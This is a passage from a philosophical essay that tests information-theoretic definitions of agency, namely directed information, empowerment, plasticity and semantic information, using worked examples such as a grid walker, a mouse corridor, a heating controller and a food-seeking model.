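where the sum runs over the steps *i* from 1 to *n*, and X(1:i) means everything *X* has emitted up to step *i*. At each step one counts the bits that the history of *X* adds to a prediction of *Y* by someone who already knows the history of *Y*. Massey's measure suits systems with feedback, such as a controller and a room, because the mutual information between the two sequences is exactly the sum of the directed information one way and the directed information the other way. But it works on observed frequencies, as transfer entropy does, and the barometer would fool it too.

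### Intervening instead of watching

In 2008, Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani therefore built interventions into the measure. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) summarises the procedure. An experimenter sets *X* to various values, chosen independently of everything else, and records how *Y* responds. This gives the probabilities P(*Y* = *y* | do(*X* = *x*)). The information flow from *X* to *Y* is the mutual information between the chosen values of *X* and the resulting values of *Y*. Setting a barometer does not change the weather, so the information flow from the barometer to the storm is 0 bits.

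Information flow also avoids a problem with mutual information, which fell to 0 for the heating controller in the cold store. The information flow there is 1 bit if the experimenter sets "cold" and "warm" equally often, because the experiment supplies the variation missing from the climate.

The result of an intervention depends on what else is held fixed. Setting the push button gives 0 bits if the lamp starts in a random state, and 1 bit if the lamp's starting state is held fixed. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) stresses that information flow and transfer entropy both go wrong unless one holds the right set of other causes fixed, and leaves open how to find that set. It recommends using information flow to establish what affects what, and transfer entropy to describe how much predictive information passes along links already known to be causal.

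The result also depends on how often the experimenter chooses each value. An experimenter who sets "cold" only one time in eight gets 0.54 bits from the same faultless controller. One way to avoid this arbitrary choice is to use the mix of settings that gives the highest figure, as empowerment does.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, introduced the measure in 2005. They treat the world as a communication channel that a system uses to send messages to itself. The system puts a message in by acting and reads it back later through its sensors. If *A* is a sequence of *n* actions and *S* is the sensor reading when they are over, empowerment is the capacity of that channel,

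E = max I(A; S),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions on the action sequences. Mutual information is symmetric, but capacity is not, because it assumes complete control over one end. One can compute it from ordinary observations, as Salge and colleagues note, only after ruling out common causes and any influence running backwards from the sensor to the actions.

A small grid world shows how the numbers work. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, place a system on an endless square grid. At each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. Nothing is random, so once the actions are known no uncertainty about the position remains, and I(A; S) is simply H(S). That entropy is highest when every reachable cell is equally likely, which makes empowerment the logarithm of the number of reachable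 cells. There are 4 cells at distance 1, 8 at distance 2, 12 at distance 3 and so on, plus the starting cell, so in *n* steps

E = log₂(2n² + 2n + 1).

One step gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Two steps give log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, and five steps give log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

The maximum in the definition matters even here. Of the 25 two-step sequences, five end where they began. A system that picked all 25 with equal probability would end in the starting cell too often, and its actions would convey only 3.54 bits. To reach 3.70, it has to favour the sequences that lead to the far corners.

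A box on the grid that can't be moved blocks some paths, so five-step empowerment next to it falls to as little as 5.86 bits. If the system can push the box and see where it goes, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the system can end up in the same position with the box in different places. If the system can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as though there were no box. Only effects that reach the system's own sensors count toward its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

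Empowerment is too narrow a measure of agency in one respect. It measures the influence a system could use, whereas the general definition of agency requires only influence on the world. If Ana posts a letter and never hears what became of it, she has still acted, and the letter may change a great deal. But her empowerment includes only what she notices, perhaps seeing the letter drop into the box.

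Empowerment depends on what a system knows as well as on its sensors. Someone who can press the lamp's button has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp if they know whether it is on, and 0 bits if they don't. *Active Inference* (2026) separates the control a system could have in principle, given how the world really works, from the control it believes it has. A prisoner who wrongly thinks the door is locked has more control in principle than they believe they have.

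Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a general-purpose goal, not as a definition of agency. They wanted a goal that would help animals or robots do well when they have nothing specific to aim at, and summed it up as keeping one's options open. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment, but say that the evidence is not yet conclusive. Empowerment would still be well defined if this hypothesis were false.

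### Whose influence is it?

Klyubin and colleagues introduce the calculation by imagining an agent with what they call "free will", whose actions do not depend on the state of anything else. This assumption is a step in the calculation. One deletes the arrow from the sensor to the actions in the causal diagram, as in any intervention, and asks what would happen under each sequence of actions. The real system's actions may still have all their usual causes, so the measure does not require libertarian free will. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about its own version of the measure, in which the policy that achieves the maximum is used to score a situation and does not predict what the person in it will do.

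However, empowerment describes a system's position more than the system itself. A brick fitted with the grid walker's motors and sensors, but with nothing to operate them, would have the same five-step empowerment as the walker, 5.93 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explicitly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between a system and its environment. Describing the system itself requires either a measure of its actual influence, given how it behaves, or, alongside empowerment, a measure of how its behaviour depends on what it senses.

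### Plasticity and the generalized measure

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) supply both measures in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. In their set-up, a system and its environment take turns. The system emits an action from one finite set and the environment emits an observation from another, with at least two symbols in each set. Formally, an agent is any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is any rule that does the same for the next observation. The rules involve no goals, rewards or bodies.

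Massey's directed information requires both sequences to start at the beginning and have the same length. Abel and colleagues wanted to compare any stretch of observations with any stretch of actions, for instance to ask how much a system's first week affected its second. Let X(a:b) be what *X* emits from step *a* to step *b*, and Y(c:d) what *Y* emits from step *c* to step *d*. Their generalized directed information is

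I(X(a:b) → Y(c:d)) = Σ I(W(i); Y(i) | K(i)),

with the sum running over *i* from max(a,c) to *d*.

The measure is a sum over the steps in the window of *Y*, leaving out any before the window of *X* opens. At each step, someone who knows K(i), which is everything *Y* has emitted so far and everything *X* emitted before its own window, has some uncertainty about what *Y* will emit. The step adds the number of bits by which this uncertainty falls when they also learn W(i), which is what *X* has emitted within its window up to now. If both windows cover the whole history, the measure is the same as Massey's. If the window of *X* opens after the window of *Y* has closed, the measure is 0.

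The condition on what *X* did before its window guards against crediting signals in the window with the effects of earlier ones. Suppose that a 0 from *X* at step 1 forces both a 0 from *X* at step 3 and a 0 from *Y* at step 4. Without the condition, step 3 would seem to influence step 4, although both only reflect step 1. The condition covers only recorded signals, not hidden causes like the air pressure. Hidden causes can't arise in the formal set-up, because each rule depends only on the shared history and its own private randomness. In a real house, though, a weak power supply might disturb both the controller and the heater, and someone applying the formula to measurements would have to rule that out separately.

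Plasticity is the generalized directed information from observations to actions, at its maximum over whatever set of environments one is considering:

plasticity = max I(O(a:b) → A(c:d)).

If the set contains just one environment, plasticity is the influence that observations actually have on the system in that environment. Adding environments can raise plasticity but never lower it. When the action comes first in each step, the sum counts only observations that arrived before the action.

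Abel and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean the influence of a system's observations on its outputs. This is more basic than what the word means in neuroscience, where it refers to lasting changes in the connections between neurons, or in machine learning, where it usually refers to the capacity to keep learning. The heating controller has plasticity because its output depends on its reading, even though it never learns anything. Abel and colleagues note that one could instead measure how observations influence a system's memory or internal state, and that most of the mathematics would carry over. Their definition does not include Dretske's requirement that an agent must have learned its responses.

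Plasticity also does not depend on whether the observations are useful. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, trained a simulated agent to seek plasticity and gave it a choice of two rooms. In one it could move freely and predictably, and in the other every action sent it to a random place. The agent went to the random room because it had the most unpredictable observations to react to there.

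Abel and colleagues redefine empowerment by applying the same formula from actions to observations and taking the maximum over a set of agents. If the set contains only one agent, the result is that agent's actual influence. If it contains every agent that fixes its actions in advance, regardless of what it observes, the result is Klyubin and colleagues' measure.

### The mirror and the limit

The central result is that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. The short proof relies on agents and environments being the same kind of mathematical object, a rule that maps histories to symbols, so swapping the names "action" and "observation" turns one into the other. In poker, for example, Alice's moves are Bob's observations and Bob's moves are hers, and how much Bob's play depends on Alice's is also how much she influences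 him. If Alice has more chips, she can make more different bets, which raises her empowerment and gives Bob more to respond to.

An environment can therefore deprive any system of empowerment or plasticity. However skilled a system is, it has no empowerment if its environment doesn't respond to its actions.

The two quantities also trade off against each other. For a given window of actions and a given window of observations, the system's actual empowerment from those actions to those observations, plus its actual plasticity from those observations to those actions, can't exceed the capacity of whichever window can carry less information. A window's capacity is the number of steps in it times the logarithm of the number of available symbols. (Abel and colleagues write the number of steps as *b* − *a*, but a window that includes both its ends has *b* − *a* + 1.) With two possible actions,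 two possible observations and ten steps, the limit on the sum is 10 bits. An action that only repeats an earlier observation gives the environment no new information, so every bit of an action that reflects the past is unavailable for influencing the future. This tradeoff applies only within the same pair of windows, so a system may mostly respond to its environment in one period and mostly influence it in the next.

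Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of *n* + 1 rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines whether the light is on. The mouse's control over the light increases steadily from room to room until it is complete in the rightmost room. The mouse has the most plasticity in the leftmost room and the most empowerment in the rightmost.

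Suppose, to simplify slightly, that the lever has two positions. In the middle room, the lever sets the light half the time and a fair coin sets it the other half, so the light matches the lever three times in four. Any mouse there can convey at most 0.19 bits per step to itself through the light, and the light can convey at most 0.81 bits per step to the mouse's later behaviour. These limits are 0 and 1 in the leftmost room, and 1 and 0 in the rightmost. A mouse in the rightmost room that copies the last light with its lever will keep both unchanged forever, and it will learn nothing because the light only shows what the mouse did.

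### When both are above zero

Abel and colleagues suggest that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. They call this speculation and leave the conceptual analysis for later work. It is one of the few definitions of agency precise enough to test with arithmetic, and it is appealing because a system can act on information only if things can affect it and it can affect things.

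Suppose the mouse in the middle room is replaced by one of four simple devices. The first always holds the lever up. The second sets the lever by a coin toss at each step. The third follows a fixed lookup table, with the lever up if the last light was on and down if it was off. The fourth uses the same table, but a loose contact makes it move the lever the wrong way one time in ten. "Actual" empowerment is the influence of the device as it behaves, and "potential" empowerment is the most influence that any device at that lever could have.

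| Device | Plasticity (bits per step) | Actual empowerment | Potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Lookup table | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Lookup table with a loose contact | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The definition correctly implies that neither the constant device nor the coin toss is an agent on either reading of "empowerment", because neither responds to anything. The coin toss has as much influence as the room allows and its outputs are fully undetermined, but unpredictable output alone is not enough for agency under this definition.

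The verdict on the lookup table depends on which empowerment one means. Its actual empowerment is 0, because anyone who knows the past lights can work out what the lever will do, and so learning the lever's position adds nothing to a prediction of the next light. The same holds for every system whose actions follow without chance from what it has observed. Lucas and Precup ran into this in a two-state test world. When they optimised a system for plasticity, it settled on a policy without any randomness, with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. The policy with the most actual empowerment picked its actions partly at random. On this reading, the lookup table is not an agent, but it becomes one when its contact works loose, which can't be right. (Plasticity likewise vanishes in a deterministic environment, so the problem is bound up with determinism in general.)

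Potential empowerment avoids this result. The lookup table then counts as an agent to a small degree, as a heating controller would under the general definition. But the constant device has the same potential empowerment, so this half of the test shows only that the lever is connected. The test must rely on plasticity to distinguish one device from another.

Under either reading, a system can also have plasticity and empowerment above zero without the connection between them that the schema for agency requires. For example, a controller might have two sensors and two outputs. One sensor detects daylight and makes a relay click, but the relay is wired to nothing. The other sensor measures the temperature of the room, which depends on a heater that the controller turns on and off by tossing a coin. Plasticity is above zero because daylight affects the relay. Empowerment, actual as well as potential,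 is above zero because the heater output affects the temperature reading. Yet no information that the controller receives makes any difference to what it later senses. One could repair the definition by setting the observation, letting the system respond in its usual way, and measuring the information flow from the observation through the action to what happens next.

### Is the environment an agent too?

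Abel and colleagues' central result implies, awkwardly for their definition, that any agent's environment is also an agent. A system's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity and vice versa, so if both are above zero for the system, both are above zero for the environment. This is harmless in the poker game, where Alice's environment is Bob. In a house, however, it makes the room an agent whenever the controller is one, because the air, the walls and the weather outside act on the controller in exactly the same sense as it acts on them.

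Comparing the amounts of empowerment and plasticity does not settle which side is the real agent. Any test that treats the two quantities alike, such as their sum or the smaller of the two, must give both sides the same score. A test that gives empowerment more weight than plasticity does separate the sides, but badly, because it would make the mouse the agent in the rightmost room and the corridor the agent in the leftmost one, even though the mouse is the same animal in both.

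One could also accept the consequence and treat "agent" as a role that each of two things can have from the other's point of view. The formalism permits this reading, but as a definition of agency it would rule out very little. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam affect each other's motion, and with small random disturbances each would pass the test. A stone and the frost around it would also pass, given suitable choices of what to call their actions. Whether something counts as an agent would then depend almost entirely on where one draws the boundary and which variables one treats as signals.

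Looking inside the system is more promising. Abel and colleagues' variant, which measures the effect of observations on a system's internal state, at least distinguishes a device with a memory from one that only reacts. But rooms have internal states too. The walls of Ana's house store yesterday's heat, which affects what the controller reads this morning. Memory can break the symmetry between controller and room only if it is of a particular kind, perhaps the kind Butlin requires, where a system comes to produce its outputs because of what they lead to. Ana has that kind of memory, but neither the controller nor the room does.

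Klyubin and colleagues briefly mention another difference between the walker and the maze when they imagine a predator in the maze. Once the predator has eaten the walker, every action has the same effect, so the walker's empowerment drops to zero, while the maze continues as before. The walker has to respond to the predator in time to be able to act later, but the maze's continuation doesn't depend on how it responds to the walker.

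## Information a system needs to stay in existence

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes a measure of semantic information, which it defines as the part of a system's information about its environment that the system causally needs to stay in existence. The mutual information between a bacterium and the pond it swims in is the same in both directions. But the bacterium may die without that information, while the pond will last either way, so only the bacterium has semantic information. The measure relies on the kind of difference that separated the walker from the maze, and it removes the symmetry that made a room an agent whenever its heating controller was one.

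The definition also doesn't depend on how a system came to be the way it is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted it to apply to synthetic organisms, which have no history of natural selection. For the same reason, it can apply to Ludwig's person who came into existence five minutes ago.

### From correlation to survival

The basic calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the world into a system *X* and an environment *Y*, and give a probability to every combination of their starting states.
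2. Choose a timescale τ.
3. Measure the system's viability at time τ as its negative entropy, V = −H(X(τ)) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).
4. Go back to the start and scramble the correlation. Each state of *X* and each state of *Y* stays as probable as before, but the two become independent, so that p(x, y) turns into p(x)p(y). Then let everything run as usual.
5. Subtract the viability with scrambling from the viability without it. The difference is the value of the information.

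Entropy can be used to measure how well a system stays alive because it describes how widely the system's probability is spread over its possible states, and only a tiny share of those states are living ones. On one estimate, the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have around 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements for every arrangement that makes a living *E. coli*. Suppose a simpler system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and can keep itself going in 2¹⁰ of them. By an approximate bound that Kolchinsky and Wolpert derive, its chance of being in one of those 2¹⁰ states is at most (100 − H)/(100 − 10), where H is its entropy in bits. If H is 82, that chance is at most 0.2.

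Low entropy is necessary for survival but not sufficient. A mouse frozen solid, for example, has low entropy but is dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so measuring entropy would not reveal a change from one into the other.

A rock, a hurricane and a bird illustrate the calculation. Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them more likely to crumble within a year, and hurricanes moved to other patches of warm Caribbean water are in much the same condition an hour later. But if a bird that remembers where it hid food is moved to a random forest, its memories no longer match the hiding places, and it is more likely to starve within the year. The bird's information therefore has a high value, while that of the rock and the hurricane has almost none.

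Full scrambling shows whether a system's information matters, but not which part of it. For example, a system might have one bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect it. To isolate the bit that matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the information. They merge some states of the environment, so that the system can no longer distinguish them, and check whether the system's viability changes. Of the mergers that leave viability unchanged, they pick the one that preserves the least mutual information. That remaining mutual information is the amount of semantic information, in this case 1 bit out of 1,001.

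This version of the measure covers information that a system has at the start, such as the bird's memories. Another version covers information that the system picks up later, as a bacterium does when it senses nutrients, by applying the same procedure to the transfer entropy from the environment to the system.

### A system looking for food

The food-seeking model in the same paper is small enough to check by hand. Five locations lie in a row, and food is equally likely to be in any one of them. The system starts in location 3 with the food's true location as its target. It moves towards the target and eats as soon as the food is at most one place away. If it goes five steps without eating, it dies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give death an entropy of 100 bits, since there are many more ways of being dead than of being alive.

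At the start, the target and the food share log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But food in location 2, 3 or 4 is already within reach, so the system gains nothing from knowing which of the three it is. Merging them leaves three groups, {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}, with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The information that remains is

−(1/5 log₂ 1/5 + 3/5 log₂ 3/5 + 1/5 log₂ 1/5) = 0.464 + 0.442 + 0.464 = 1.37 bits.

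The other 0.95 bits only distinguish the three middle locations from one another. Any grouping that preserved less information would fail. If location 1 joined the middle group, for example, the system would sometimes starve because it stayed at 3 when the food was at 1.

We can also estimate the information's value. Full scrambling makes the target random, so there are 25 equally likely pairs of target and food. The system starves if the food is at 1 and the target is 3, 4 or 5, or if the food is at 5 and the target is 1, 2 or 3. These are 6 of the 25 pairs, or 24%, and 24% of 100 bits is 24 bits. The full calculation gives about 22.1 bits because it accounts for food that disappears by itself and for the entropy of the system's other states.

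The 22.1 bits measure viability rather than information, and they depend on the 100 bits assigned to death. Assigning 50 bits to death would roughly halve the 22.1 but leave the semantic information at 1.37 bits. Dividing 22.1 by 2.32 gives about 9.5, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the thermodynamic multiplier. Acquiring a bit of correlation takes at least *kT* ln 2 of work, the same amount Szilard's engine gains from a bit, so the benefit here is about 9.5 times the minimum work required. The ratio can be enormous for real food. In another of their examples, a system uses one bit to identify which of two places has a hamburger containing a million joules.

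In a variant of the model, the system moves away from its target. It starts with the same 2.32 bits, but their value is now about −13.7 bits. The system would do better with a random target, which would send it the right way some of the time. The amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits, because it includes all the bits that affect viability, whether they raise or lower it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert welcome negative values because philosophers often require that a meaningful state be able to misrepresent the world. But this system's target is perfectly accurate, and the value is negative because of how the system uses it.

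### Autonomous agents

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that the more semantic information a physical system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. They leave open which measure of semantic information is best for this purpose. Measuring by amount makes the avoider as much an agent as the food-seeker, while measuring by value makes it less of an agent than a rock.

The proposal does not mention undetermined choice. In the food-seeking model, the system's location and target fully determine its moves. The probabilities only describe where it might start, so they are compatible with determinism, as the heating controller's were.

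The proposal does well on some of the tests for a definition of agency. It uses only states, probabilities and interventions, and it excludes the stone, which would last just as long if its temperature were unrelated to the sunshine. It also excludes the heating controller, provided the controller lasts as long in a cold room as in a warm one.

### What simulated organisms need

In the food-seeking model, the layout sets the dividing line between useful and useless information. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues looked for such a line in a more realistic setting in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023). Their simulated forager crosses a field in a straight line, burning fuel, and turns only when it detects food within a distance *R*. It collects any food that comes within a shorter distance *r*. They measured viability as the forager's expected lifetime,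 and scrambled its information by adding noise to its sensor. At noise level η, the forager sets off in a random direction up to 180η degrees to either side of the food, and each detection gives it log₂(1/η) bits.

In 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels, noise hardly shortened the forager's life up to a certain level, beyond which lifetimes fell steeply. This threshold follows from geometry, because a forager that aims slightly wrong still gets the food if it passes within a distance *r* of it. At the limit of its sensor's range, *R*, its aim can therefore be off by as much as arcsin(r/R). If *R* is twice *r*, that is 30 degrees, which corresponds to a noise level of 1/6 and log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits of information per detection. More precision only shortens the path a little. The threshold didn't depend on the forager's speed or metabolism, and it was the same for three other search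 strategies.

In the model, when food is plentiful enough for the forager's speed, the forager survives almost indefinitely even if its sensor is pure noise. It then has no semantic information, although the same forager has plenty where food is scarcer. This is also a problem for defining agency by semantic information, because moving an animal to a place with unlimited food does not seem to make it less of an agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest judging a system by the starting conditions under which its information is most valuable, which might help. But faster food growth changes how the environment behaves at every step, and no choice of starting conditions can undo that.

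Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, found a similar pattern in a simulated bacterium. It keeps going straight unless the number of nutrients around it is falling, in which case it tumbles in a random direction. Normally it can count up to nine nutrients. The researchers lowered this limit step by step and recorded how many bacteria were still alive after 200 steps. Survival dropped by no more than 10% as long as the bacterium could count to three in the scarcest environment and to four in two richer ones. In the scarcest environment, survival rose roughly in a straight line with transfer entropy, whereas in the richer ones extra information eventually made little difference. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) reports a talk in which Maurizio Magarini, one of Brand's co-authors, concluded that bacteria can survive as well as possible without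 maximising mutual information.

*The Physics of Life*, a review by Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), lists further thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators and in Daisy World, a model planet whose black and white daisies regulate its temperature by absorbing or reflecting sunlight. The Daisy World result is weaker than the others. In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) treated the daisies as the agent and the share of habitable land they cover as their viability. They left out the scrambling because it would have taken too much computation, so they measured how daisies and climate vary together, but not which of those correlations the daisies need.

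None of these three simulations uses negative entropy as its viability function, so it matters what determines viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote in 2018 that the scientist decides, from outside the system. Bartlett and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, now describe viability as emerging from the system's own dynamics. I think the later description fits the forager fairly well, because a forager without fuel stops moving and never starts again, however a scientist defines viability. I find it harder to see why a planet's dynamics should single out the area covered by daisies.

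### Acting at the cost of one's life

Suppose Ana runs into a burning house to rescue a stranger. She knows which room he is in, and she dies because she acts on this knowledge. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account, her information had negative value. They say that a bacterium that senses food and swims away from it behaves "pathologically", and by the same measure so did Ana. Yet her belief about the room was true, and she used it as she intended.

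Using the amount of semantic information would avoid this result, since information that hastens her death still counts. But it would still fail for a person who has an hour to live, whatever she does, and spends it writing to her sister. What she knows about the pen, the paper and her sister doesn't affect how long she lives, so over that hour this knowledge contains no semantic information by either measure. Yet she is clearly acting when she writes the letter.

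Kolchinsky and Wolpert could reply that they define agents, not actions. For humans, they recommend timescales on which information affects survival, from a tenth of a second to a hundred years, and for most of her life the letter-writer used information to feed herself and cross roads safely. This shows that she is an agent, but it doesn't explain why writing the letter is something she does and her heartbeat is not, even though the signals that regulate her heart do far more to keep her alive.

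They also argue that staying in existence is a precondition for almost any other goal. That makes survival a good stand-in for a system's goals when those goals are unknown, though Ana's rescue is one exception.

Another option is to add further biological goals. Bartlett and colleagues count growth and replication, along with survival, as goals that organisms have by nature. For populations, the effect of information on growth can be calculated exactly. Suppose each year is wet or dry with equal probability, and a plant leaves offspring only if it is the right type for that year. Without any cue, the best strategy is to produce half of each type, so half the offspring are the wrong type. A perfect cue carries 1 bit and doubles the population's growth rate. A cue that is wrong one time in ten carries 0.53 bits and multiplies the growth rate by about 1.44, or 2^0.53.

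If the goal is replication, a parent who dies saving her children may be using information successfully. But a mule has no descendants and still uses information to find water, so replication can only supplement survival as the standard. Neither goal covers someone who dies for a stranger or a political cause.

### Machines with a task

A firefighting drone has a battery that lasts one hour and can't be recharged. It finds fires with its camera, puts them out, and shuts down for good when the hour is up. Scrambling the camera's input wouldn't change how long the drone lasts, so the drone has no semantic information. A cleaning robot that finds its own way back to its charger does have some, but only its information about the charger counts, because its information about dirt doesn't help it keep running.

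One can defend these verdicts by stressing the word "autonomous". The definition is meant for systems whose goals are their own, and the drone's goal comes from its builder, as the thermostat's purpose did on Dretske's account. I find this defense reasonable for the drone, but it doesn't apply to the letter-writer, because nobody assigned her goal to her.

The alternative is to measure viability as success at the task. Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025) take roughly this approach in *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*. In their model, the system is a cancer cell that absorbs a drug, and the viability function describes how well the drug works. The calculation may well help doctors avoid wasting the drug, but the goal is still the doctors' rather than the cell's. Kolchinsky and Wolpert developed their definition to avoid relying on assigned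 goals, because information defined by such a goal has meaning for whoever assigned it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) widens the standard differently, by counting internal structure as relevant if it matters for viability, prediction or control. That standard would include the drone, which controls fires, but also the heating controller, which controls the temperature of a room.

*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) drops the requirement that information help a system survive. Its method is to erase information in a system and see how the range of the system's possible futures changes. The letter-writer's knowledge and the drone's camera images would both count, since erasing either would change what happens next. But the warmth of a stone in the sun would count too, so without survival or some other goal, the definition again has trouble excluding the stone.

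### Survival through someone else's information

An artificial pancreas measures a person's blood sugar and delivers the insulin she needs. Suppose every unconscious patient in a ward were connected to one. If someone swapped the devices' stored settings between patients, some of the patients would die. A patient's survival therefore depends on the correlation between her and her device, so she has semantic information about the device under the measure for stored information, although she isn't doing anything.

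Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the artificial pancreas and suggest a separate measure for it, based on the information that flows from the system to its environment. This measure describes the case better, but the original one still attributes the information to the patient. Using the measure for information a system acquires over time only partly solves the problem. The insulin is an influence of the environment on the patient's body, and if the dose depends on anything besides her present state, such as a reading from an hour ago, scrambling this influence could also kill her.

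The hurricane raises the same difficulty. It survived scrambling only because every place it could go was warm sea. If the starting conditions also include land, where hurricanes do not form, and the timescale is a few days, scrambling puts some hurricanes ashore, where they die out. The correlation between hurricanes and warm water is then valuable. But a hurricane ashore weakens because it has lost its source of energy, not because it has responded wrongly to anything.

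In both cases, the correlation helps the system survive, but not through anything the system does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert informally describe autonomous agents as observing their environment and responding to it in different and appropriate ways, so the benefit has to come through the agent's responses. Their formal definition leaves this condition out. One could add it by scrambling only what the system's own responses depend on and leaving every other influence on its survival in place. The patient would then have no semantic information about her device, while the bird would keep its semantic information. This requires a way to distinguish a system's responses from other changes in it.

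*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) combines survival with influence more directly. It calculates a simulated system's empowerment only over states from which the system can keep itself within safe limits. As noise increases and repairs take more resources, these states disappear, and so does the system's empowerment. This kind of test would exclude both the unconscious patient, who stays alive but can't affect anything by moving, and the woman writing to her sister, who can't do anything to keep herself alive.

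## Where alternatives come from if determinism is true

A measure of influence needs variables that could take more than one value. A variable with only one possible value has zero entropy, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. If determinism is true, the exact past allows only one value for every variable. Unless something supplies a range of possible values, all influence is therefore zero, and the definition of agency is incompatible with determinism, contrary to its purpose.

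### Zero influence in a deterministic house

Abel and colleagues report this result for plasticity, the influence of a system's observations on its actions. A deterministic environment forces plasticity to zero, whatever the system is like. In such an environment, each observation follows from the actions before it. Anyone who knows the earlier actions can work out the observations, which therefore add nothing to a prediction of the next action. At every step *i*,

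H(A(i) | earlier actions) − H(A(i) | earlier actions and observations) = 0.

Similarly, a system that follows one fixed deterministic rule, like the lookup table in the mouse's corridor, has zero actual empowerment because its observations determine its actions. Plasticity is still possible if only the system is deterministic, and empowerment is still possible if only the environment is. But if determinism is true of the whole world, the system and its environment are both deterministic, and both quantities are zero.

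The heating controller shows this in a simplified house, where the next reading is always "warm" if the heater is on and "cold" if it is off. Suppose we know that the first reading is "cold". The heater comes on, the reading turns to "warm", the heater goes off, the reading turns to "cold", and the cycle repeats forever. Every entropy in the formulas is 0, so the controller has 0 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of actual empowerment, even though it works perfectly and the room's temperature depends on it.

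Abel and colleagues concede that the result may look puzzling, but explain that a deterministic environment could not have been otherwise, so it gives the system nothing to react to. They expect a variant of plasticity based on beliefs or memories to avoid the problem, because a system that can store only five observations has forgotten some earlier ones by step seven, and its environment may then look random to it. But this helps only if the probabilities describe what the system can predict from its memory. If they describe what follows from the exact starting state, the forgetful system has zero plasticity too.

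### Four ways to restore the spread

The table gives the controller's influence over one cycle in the simplified house: a reading, the heater's response and the next reading.

| Source of the spread | Reading to heater (bits) | Heater to next reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact starting state known) | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about the first reading | 1 | 0 |
| Interventions | 1 | 1 |
| Maximizing over deterministic rules only | 0 | 0 |
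| Maximizing over all rules, including random ones | 1 | 1 |
| Coarse-graining | up to 1 | up to 1 |

*Uncertainty about the starting state* restores the information passing from the reading to the heater, but not from the heater to the next reading. If an observer gives each first reading a probability of ½, the reading and the heater share 1 bit. The total never grows, however long the controller runs, because the first reading settles everything later. The heater still conveys nothing to the next reading, since anyone who has seen the first reading knows what the heater will do. It conveys something only if the observer is also uncertain about the controller's own workings. If a speck of dust reverses the controller's response one time in ten, and nobody knows where the speck is, the heater conveys 0.47 bits, even though dust obeys deterministic laws too. If these probabilities express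 an observer's ignorance, the variation is in the observer's description. They can also be the frequencies of cold and warm evenings over a winter, in which case the variation is in the world, but across the winter and not within any single evening.

*Interventions* give 1 bit for each link even when we know the starting state, because the experimenter chooses the mix of settings, as in the cold store. The responses still come from wiring that is in the world. In a deterministic world, the past also fixes what the experimenter does, so only one setting occurs on a given evening. Any claim about the other setting is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the experimenter had chosen it.

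*Maximizing over possible policies* doesn't supply alternatives if every policy is deterministic. Abel and colleagues define empowerment as a maximum over a set of agents, and plasticity as a maximum over a set of environments. The maximum compares the members one at a time, and each deterministic member scores 0, however varied the set is. Abel and colleagues suggest generating the set of environments by interventions, as when researchers switch a learning program from one Atari game to another. If all the games are deterministic, the program's plasticity relative to that set is still 0, unless we also treat the choice of game as random. The controller's empowerment rises to 1 bit only because the set of policies includes tossing a coin. This figure describes real features of the heater and the room, but not how the actual controller behaves, and it depends on which policies someone counts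 as possible. Abel and colleagues mention a robot's body and its computing budget as limits one might impose.

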